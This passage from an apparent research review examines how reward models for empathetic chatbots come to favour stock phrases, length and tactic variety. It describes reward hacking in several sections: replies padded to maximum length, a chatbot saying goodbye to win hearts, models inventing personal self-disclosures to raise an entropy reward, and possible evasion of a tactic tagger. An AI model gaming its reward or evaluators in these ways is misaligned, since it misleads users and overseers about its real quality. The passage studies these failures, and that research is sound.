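The experiment can't really support the second half of that conclusion, because the researchers never asked GPT-4 about the individual dimensions. It gave each conversation one overall label, which they compared with every dimension. An average of several ratings also contains less noise than a single rating, so almost any reasonable predictor would fit the average best. Kumar and colleagues asked about each quality separately and found that Gemini was good at judging some and poor at judging others.

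The users' comments are better evidence about formulaic replies. Users commonly complained that the chatbot used overly formal or generic language, offered solutions before acknowledging feelings, and repeated itself. One wrote, "it seems like you have one suggestion and repeating it." These users had talked to the chatbot about their own concerns rather than just reading single replies. But Shayegani and colleagues list the most common complaints without counting them, and the complaints about repetition are mostly about repeated advice, not repeated sympathy.

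The researchers then built a system to meet these complaints, and in doing so prescribed a set of stock phrases. Their instructions for distressing topics tell GPT-4o to "always use phrases" that calm the user down, and supply examples such as "you are not alone, I am here to help you". GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's side of many conversations according to these instructions. The rewritten conversations had two uses:

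1. They served as training examples for small add-on modules, called adapters, that make a language model more empathetic.
2. They taught the reward models what to prefer, since the training objective placed a rewritten conversation above the original and the original above a deliberately cold version.

On distressing topics, Llama 3 8B scored 0.27 out of 1 unchanged, 0.66 with the instructions in its prompt and 0.87 with an adapter. The adapters and the reward model learned from the same kind of text, so the high score partly measures how closely the adapter's replies resemble what the researchers had asked for. In the sample conversation, someone with cancer asks how checkpoint inhibitors, a type of drug, work. The prompted model and the adapter both add that the person is "not alone in this journey" and promise support "every step of the way", phrases that would suit almost any illness.

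This shows that a modern reward model can favour stock reassurance because its makers put the phrases into the preferred examples. It isn't reward hacking, because the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning and the system did what they wanted. No users rated the finished system, so we don't know whether they would have found it less generic. Shayegani and colleagues say it still needs human evaluation.

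### A reward model exploited through length

*Echo-N1* uses its reward models in reinforcement learning. Its developers, Team Echo, wanted to train Qwen3-32B as an AI companion and compared two ways of scoring empathy.

The first was a scalar reward model, which reads a conversation and outputs a number. It was an existing model, WorldPM-72B, fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse replies. The second was a generative judge, a language model that writes an analysis of the user's situation before deciding which of two replies is better. During training, the judge compares each new reply with a fixed reference answer, and the reward is 1 if it prefers the new reply and 0 if it doesn't.

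The scalar model looked better on a fixed set of test pairs, choosing the preferred reply in 98% of cases, and in 78% when the replies came from an unfamiliar source. The generative judge scored 93% and 69%, but its test was stricter because it had to choose the same reply again after the two were swapped.

The scalar reward model failed early in reinforcement learning. Within a few steps, replies grew to the maximum permitted length, and the reward rose with length regardless of content. Team Echo traced this to the training pairs, in which the preferred replies were usually longer than the rejected ones, so the reward model had learned to score longer replies higher. The report includes none of these long replies, so we can't tell whether the added text was stock sympathy.

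Team Echo also tried to repair the scalar model. The exploitation began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was the model's raw score, and after about 4,000 when the reward was the estimated probability that the reply beat a reference answer. Turning that probability into a yes or no delayed the exploitation further, but neither change prevented it.

A yes-or-no reward limits what a system can gain from exaggeration, because a reply that narrowly beats the reference gets the same reward as one that beats it easily. But if the judge is biased toward "I'm so sorry to hear that", adding the phrase could turn a narrow loss into a win, which gets the full reward.

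With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and replies did not suddenly lengthen. This is encouraging, but the generative judge ran alongside a second reward for sounding human, and it is unclear whether the scalar model did too, so the two may not be directly comparable. The report also doesn't count phrases or compare the wording of replies to different users, so a system that opened every reply the same way could have produced the same smooth curves.

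The only printed example of the generative judge's reasoning is about specificity. A student says that memorising material for an exam is causing a breakdown. One reply calls this "very tough", says that memorising so much must be overwhelming, and asks whether the student is still memorising. The other compares forcing so much information into one's brain to torture, and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge gives the first reply 3 points out of 5 and the second 5, because the second recognises exactly what is painful, while the first one's question leads back to the task. An EPITOME classifier might well score the first reply higher for its question. But the developers chose this single example, and it doesn't test a purely stock reply, since both replies mention memorising.

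### Effusive language and the human-likeness judge

The strangest replies in *Echo-N1* came from the other reward, which was for sounding human. Team Echo first used a general-purpose language model as the judge, and the reward kept rising while the replies became odder. One printed reply is a speech about freedom and love in which the model tells the user "you are the light in my eyes" and ends with "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with 95% confidence and explained the repetition as a sign of strong emotion.

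The team collected such replies and tested several judges on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 12.5% as machine-written, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%. Low figures are partly to be expected, because these replies were included for having fooled a judge. The example still shows that a large language model can reward emotional wording that hardly anyone would take for normal conversation. But that judge was assessing human-likeness, and a judge of empathy might have marked the same speech down for ignoring the user.

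Team Echo then trained two human-likeness judges. One was given only the reply and recognised 90.6% of the collected replies, while the other was also given the conversation and recognised 31.3%. Yet when the team used the first as a reward, the system learned to write natural-sounding sentences that made little sense in context, and only the second was usable for training. The scalar empathy model had also done well on fixed test pairs and badly in training, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a reward model will resist exploitation.

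### Hearts and goodbyes

The clearest case of a newer reward model promoting a stock phrase comes from Meta's chatbot, where the phrase was a farewell. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message, which users do for about one message in a thousand. The model was trained on a million examples and received up to ten earlier turns of each conversation for context.

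The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The helpfulness score in the table comes from a separate reward model.

| Version | Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
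|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, probably because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye in every turn. This resembles the insertion test on EPITOME, in which adding one sentence was enough for a high score, except that here the chatbot learned the phrase during training. This happened even though a KL penalty was in place and replies did not get longer.

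The phrase explains only a small part of the gain in hearts, though. If "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of messages containing it from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%, but the actual increase was 28%. Han and colleagues found that the tone also became more cheerful, and they think users responded to this. So training on a reward can produce an obvious stock phrase and still increase the number of hearts users choose to give.

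Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, the baseline's reply to a user having a bad day begins "Sorry to hear that your day is going badly" and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted score opens in almost the same way but adds that "tough times are temporary", lists some resources and drops the closing question. Both replies contain the stock sympathy, so it can't explain the difference in score. An EPITOME reward would have favoured the question. So the formula a system adopts depends on the reward, and a reward from real users can produce one too.

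### Adding stock sympathy to a reply

The most direct test of a language-model judge would be to score a reply, add "I'm so sorry to hear that" and score it again. No one seems to have published such a test, so it is unclear whether these judges overrate stock sympathy.

The nearest comparison is in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), where language models wrote answers to patients or edited physicians' answers. Two judges, Qwen3 and Llama 3, found the models' versions more empathetic than the physicians' in over 90% of cases. But the models could change much more than the opening sentence, so the result doesn't show what the judges responded to. The judges disagreed more often when both answers came from a language model, which suggests they are better at noticing when a reply expresses no empathy than at ranking two warm replies.

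There is some reason to expect a judge to favour the phrase. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) trained a model to predict people's empathy ratings from the words in a reply, and "sorry" and "really sorry" had some of the largest positive weights. A reward model trained on ratings like these could learn the same association. But replies that include "sorry" may also differ in other ways, and this analysis can't separate the effect of the word from the effects of those differences.

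A good test would also add a neutral sentence of the same length, because some judges prefer longer replies, and a specific sentence that mentions something from the message. It should include messages with good news, as Lee and colleagues suggested for benchmarks, because any rise in score for the stock phrase would be an error there. After bad news, a small rise might be reasonable, since the phrase does express concern. A rise as large as the one for the specific sentence would be worrying, because training would then not favor the specific sentence, which is harder to write.

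## Which changes to the reward reduce the formula?

A reward can favour stock sympathy because the scorer ignores the message being answered, because the scale gives full marks to sentences that suit almost anyone, or because training amplifies whatever the model already writes most often. Each change that researchers have tried removes only part of this incentive.

| Change to the reward | What stops paying | What can still pay |
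|---|---|---|
| Make the score depend on the message | Giving everyone the same reply | Stock phrases that suit the mood of the message |
| Train the scorer on replies that are wrong in context | Replies that belong to another conversation | Formulas missing from the training examples |
| Reward a target level instead of a maximum | Adding sympathy and questions to every reply | A stock phrase at the right level |
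| Reward variety | Repeating the previous turn or the most common reply | The same formula in other words, or for other people |
| Penalise formulas as they appear | A pattern that someone has described | Patterns that nobody has described yet |

### Making the score depend on the message

PARTNER's mutual-information term was an early attempt to reward replies for fitting the message. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) applies a related idea to general-purpose reward models, using a decoder that infers the prompt from a reply. Given pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the decoder picked the preferred one only about half the time, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so knowing that a reply fits the prompt doesn't show which one is better. A bonus for fitting the message can therefore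 only supplement a judgement of quality.

A scorer can also use different criteria for each message. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write these criteria. Before each turn, the model reads the conversation, divides the weight between understanding, emotional validation and helping the person move forward, and lists what a good reply should do under each heading. Another language model then scores the candidate replies against the list. For the message about the flat, one criterion might require the reply to recognise the worry about the dog, and "That must be terrible" would not meet it.

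Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with several versions of this reward and had it talk to simulated users, whose mood determined a score of up to 100. The model scored 91 with the full method, 64 when the three weights were always equal, and 42 when six fixed criteria replaced the ones written for each turn. With the original reward from *RLVER*, it scored 47. Fifteen annotators with a background in psychology chose the full method's replies 51.5% of the time, compared with 24 to 25% for each of two systems trained with other rewards.

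This is good evidence that criteria written for the situation can make a better reward than a fixed list, although a different fixed list might have done better than the one Huang and colleagues tried. It is weaker evidence about stock phrases, which they didn't count. The generated criteria also differ from people's judgements fairly often. In 29% of 166 pairs of replies, they ranked the one people had rejected higher.

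*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) generates criteria for each user and subtracts a penalty for low-quality or padded replies. Other rewards, such as the one in *Echo-N1*, compare the reply with a reference answer to the same message. *FACES* (2026) also makes such a comparison and instructs its judge to penalise repetitive or formulaic wording. However, the judge receives one candidate at a time, so it can't detect repetition across users.

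### Training the scorer on replies that are wrong in context

Min and colleagues' scorer for counsellors' reflections made better use of the message after training on swapped replies, but it rated the original replies less accurately.

Whether the scorer still rewards the formula depends partly on the wrong replies used to train it. If they all come from messages with a different emotion, the scorer can learn that "I'm so sorry to hear that" suits bad news and not good news, and still reward it after every unhappy message. If they come from other unhappy messages, the phrase appears in both right and wrong replies, and only details such as the dog or the deadline help to tell them apart. *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication* (2021) took wrong replies from EmpatheticDialogues conversations with the same emotion and with different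 ones, but used them to train a program that retrieves example replies, not to train a reward.

The reward model in *Empathy-R1* learned from answers with the wrong emotion, from generic sentences that are common in the data, and from answers to other people's questions. It converts a question and an answer into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity. The training loss is

max(0, similarity of the bad answer − similarity of the good answer + m),

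where m is a margin. If the good answer has a similarity of 0.7, the bad one has 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two apart until the good answer leads by 0.2. During reinforcement learning, an answer then earns 1 if its similarity to the question exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. An answer just above the threshold earns as much as a far more specific one.

Twenty members of the public ranked answers from six systems and put *Empathy-R1* first 44% of the time, against 16% for the runner-up. On a second dataset its lead was smaller (38% against 28%). Its distinct-1 was 0.375, against 0.318 for the model it started from. The developers didn't train a version without the bad examples, so we don't know how much those examples contributed. The written reasoning before each answer may also have contributed, since a version without it had a distinct-1 of 0.345.

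Shi and colleagues also used a contrastive loss, but theirs separates replies by their level of empathy, not by whether they fit the message.

No one seems to have trained the EPITOME classifier on swapped pairs. A program could easily make them by attaching each Reddit reply to another post, but labelling them is harder. "I'm so sorry to hear that" still expresses concern when it answers a different unhappy post, so it would keep its score of 2 under the EPITOME rules, and a program that relabelled every swapped reply as 0 would introduce errors. The classifier could instead learn only to rank the original pair above the swapped one. It would then no longer measure exactly what EPITOME defines, but that may be necessary in a reward, because the EPITOME rules give "That must be terrible" full marks.

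### Rewarding a target level

EmpRL's matching reward removes the incentive to put every kind of sympathy into every reply, but a stock phrase at the right level still gets the full reward. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a reward against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whatever the evidence. Its training data includes the same question with opposite contexts. The model is rewarded for staying close to a target answer, the one that suits the context when nobody is applying pressure, so the target changes with the context. But an empty, neutral answer can satisfy both of the reward's main terms because it contradicts neither target. Similarly, a stock sympathy phrase could still score well if one unhappy message were swapped for another.

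### Rewarding variety in wording

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, noticed that their emotional-support model became more repetitive late in training. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several replies to the same message and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To discourage repetition, they divide each reward by

(1 + τ × similarity to the history) × (1 + τ × similarity to the other samples),

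where τ is close to 1 except when the replies are very short. With similarities of 0.5 and 0.8, a reply keeps 37% of its reward. This counteracts the amplification of common replies, since a reply earns less as the model's other samples come to resemble it.

Two language models rated the diversity of the resulting system at 78 out of 100, compared with 68 without this adjustment. Its empathy rating was slightly higher (92.7 against 91.0), but its safety rating fell from 96 to 92. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much replies overlap in wording, hardly changed, from 0.156 to 0.151. The adjustment may also discourage specific replies, because the history includes the person's own messages, and a reply that mentions the dog and the deadline resembles them more than "I'm so sorry to hear that" does.

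### MINT's reward for changing tactics

Zhan and colleagues reward variety in tactics instead of wording. Their training method, MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training), addresses the stickiness they had measured in chatbots. MINT also uses GRPO, with eight sampled replies per conversation, and its reward has up to three terms.

The quality term comes from PsychoCounsel, a reward model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of replies to counselling clients. Its developers had language models write the replies, then scored them on seven principles from professional counselling to choose the better one in each pair. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), which introduced the data, reports that its reward models pick the better reply in about 98% of test pairs.

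The other two terms use the ten fine-tuned Llama models that Zhan and colleagues used to measure stickiness. The models label the tactics in every sentence of a reply. On sentences labelled by a person, their average F1 was 0.80, with 0.94 for questions and 0.59 for reappraisal. The label counts become a distribution over the ten tactics. Each tactic's share is its count plus 0.1, divided by the total count plus 1, so no share is zero.

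The cross-turn term is the KL divergence

D = Σ Q(k) ln[Q(k)/P(k)],

where Q(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply and P(k) is its share in the supporter's previous turn. Unlike a KL penalty, this term rewards distance, in this case from the previous turn, up to a cap of 5. The within-turn term is the entropy, −Σ Q(k) ln Q(k), which is higher when a reply spreads over more tactics.

Suppose the previous turn contained two sentences of validation and two of advice. Validation and advice then each have a share of 2.1/5 = 0.42, and the other eight tactics have 0.02 each. If the new reply contains two paraphrases and two questions, those tactics have 0.42 each and the rest 0.02. The six tactics that appear in neither turn contribute nothing, and the other four give

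2 × 0.42 × ln(0.42/0.02) + 2 × 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.42) = 2.56 − 0.12 = 2.44.

| New reply | Cross-turn term | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two validations, two pieces of advice | 0 | 1.35 |
| Two validations, two questions | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| Two paraphrases, two questions | 2.44 | 1.35 |
| Eight tactics once each, including validation and advice | 1.01 | 2.16 |

The cross-turn term is highest for the complete change of tactics, and the entropy is highest for the reply that uses almost everything.

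Neither term depends on wording, so "What happened?" gets as much reward as a question about the dog. MINT also uses only the previous turn for comparison, so a system that alternated between two formulas could get 2.44 every time.

MINT rescales each term so that the lowest of the eight samples gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds the terms together and reduces the total for replies longer than 200 tokens. Zhan and colleagues want to reward variety only when it is supportive, but adding the terms doesn't guarantee this, because an unhelpful reply can still get the full point for novelty.

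### Results for the 1.7B and 4B models

Zhan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 315 turns from 50 conversations with human supporters. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on the six Lend an Ear questions. The empathy score averages the six ratings, after reversing the scores for unsolicited advice, self-oriented talk and dismissing emotions.

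| Method | Empathy, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Tactics per reply, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Stickiness, 4B | Tactics per reply, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.60 | 0.51 | 4.49 | 3.75 | 0.57 | 4.65 |
| No training, prompt lists tactics already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.63 | 3.78 | 0.40 | 4.54 |
| Quality | 4.42 | 0.65 | 6.43 | 4.62 | 0.67 | 6.58 |
| Quality and variety in word choice | 4.38 | 0.63 | 5.85 | 4.58 | 0.57 | 5.57 |
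| Quality and cross-turn term | 4.54 | 0.51 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Quality and entropy | 3.56 | 0.86 | 8.57 | 3.49 | 0.86 | 8.83 |
| All three terms | 4.25 | 0.64 | 6.77 | 4.08 | 0.72 | 7.73 |

Training on quality alone raised empathy considerably but made the replies stickier and almost three times as long. Adding the cross-turn term brought stickiness back down without lowering empathy. It raised empathy only slightly more than quality alone did (by 0.12 and 0.05 points), and the paper tests differences only against the untrained models. A prompt that listed the tactics already used reduced stickiness just as much without training, but raised empathy far less.

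As in the comparison with human supporters, the number of tactics in a reply explains much of the change in stickiness. The 1.7B model trained on quality alone had a stickiness of 65%, and random choice would give 64%. With the cross-turn term, the 1.7B model's stickiness was 51%, against 50% expected by chance. The 4B model trained with that term fell below chance, at 42% against an expected 47%. It was about ten points above chance before training, so the cross-turn term seems to have trained it to avoid repeating the previous turn's tactics.

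More than half of the gain in empathy comes from the rating for encouraging the other person to elaborate. With the cross-turn term, this rating rose from 1.55 to 4.84 for the 1.7B model and from 1.64 to 4.86 for the 4B model. But the rubric's examples of such encouragement include the generic question "What makes you feel this way?", so a model could get much of this gain with questions that suit anyone.

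Stock phrases also remain in the paper's sample replies to three different people. When trained on quality alone, the 4B model begins all three replies with "It sounds like you're carrying a lot", and the 1.7B model begins all three with "I completely understand how". With the cross-turn term, the 4B model still begins every reply with "It sounds like you're", and five of the six replies from the two models contain "You're not alone". Three examples are too few to show how common these phrases are, but they show that a model can change its tactics and keep its stock phrases.

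### How models can game the variety terms

The entropy term led to clear reward hacking. Replies from models trained on quality and entropy used more than eight of the ten tactics, including self-disclosure. The rating for self-oriented talk rose from 1.07 to 3.60 for the 1.7B model and from 1.08 to 4.23 for the 4B model. Language models have no past to share, so they presumably invented the experiences they described. Empathy fell below that of the untrained models, but the drop was statistically significant only for the 4B model. Stickiness rose to 0.86 because a reply that uses nearly every tactic can't avoid repeating tactics from the last turn. Adding the cross-turn term reduced these problems but did not remove them.

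A model may also be able to game the cross-turn term by exploiting the tagger's mistakes. In one of the printed examples, the previous turn was a question, and Zhan and colleagues describe all six tactics in the 1.7B model's reply as new. Yet the reply asks three questions, and the tagger labelled none of them as questioning. A model that learns to phrase questions in ways the tagger misses can earn reward for novelty without changing its tactics. One example doesn't show that training caused this. The tagger was very good at finding questions in its own test, but that test contained only human-written replies.

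No users took part in these tests. The judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but that check used human replies averaging 21 words, and the MINT models wrote about 170. The models answered each turn of a recorded conversation with a human supporter's earlier replies as context, because the recorded messages wouldn't make sense after a different reply. The stickiness figures therefore seem to compare a model's reply with the supporter's previous reply, so a model that used the same tactics every time could still get a low figure.

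The training conversations raise a similar doubt because their supporters were chatbots that gave advice in most turns. The cross-turn term may have taught the models to avoid advice in general rather than to respond to earlier turns. Zhan and colleagues leave live trials to future work because they would involve people confiding distressing experiences to an experimental system.

### Penalising formulas as they appear

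MINT's designers had to decide in advance what should vary. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to look for formulas during training. Every five steps, the model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looks for recurring faults in the higher-scoring ones, and adds at most one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new reply against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

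The penalties were tested on a counselling model with 35 billion parameters and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Without the penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A language model rated quality from 1 to 6 in simulated conversations. Without the penalties, quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39 while the reward kept rising. With them, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The rating for natural replies without repeated phrases or templates differed most, ending at 3.66 with the penalties and 2.52 without them. Two other language models gave similar results, but no clients or psychologists rated the conversations.

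The penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once, restating the client's words at length and offering a list of options. In one example, a client worried about a grandfather's health says prayer is all they can do. The model trained without the penalties begins "Okay, I hear you" and ends with a general offer to keep talking, while the model trained with them asks what the client is praying for.

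Baldo and colleagues also tried two changes that might have made the penalties unnecessary. They first trained on conversations containing up to four of the model's own replies, so that the reward model's input would include the repetition, but quality still declined. They then retrained the reward model on about 15,000 additional pairs, in which the preferred reply had none of the listed habits and the other had at least one. Training against the new reward model led to the same decline, with mostly different habits. These pairs targeted particular habits and did not include replies written for a different message, so context-swapped training might still work better.
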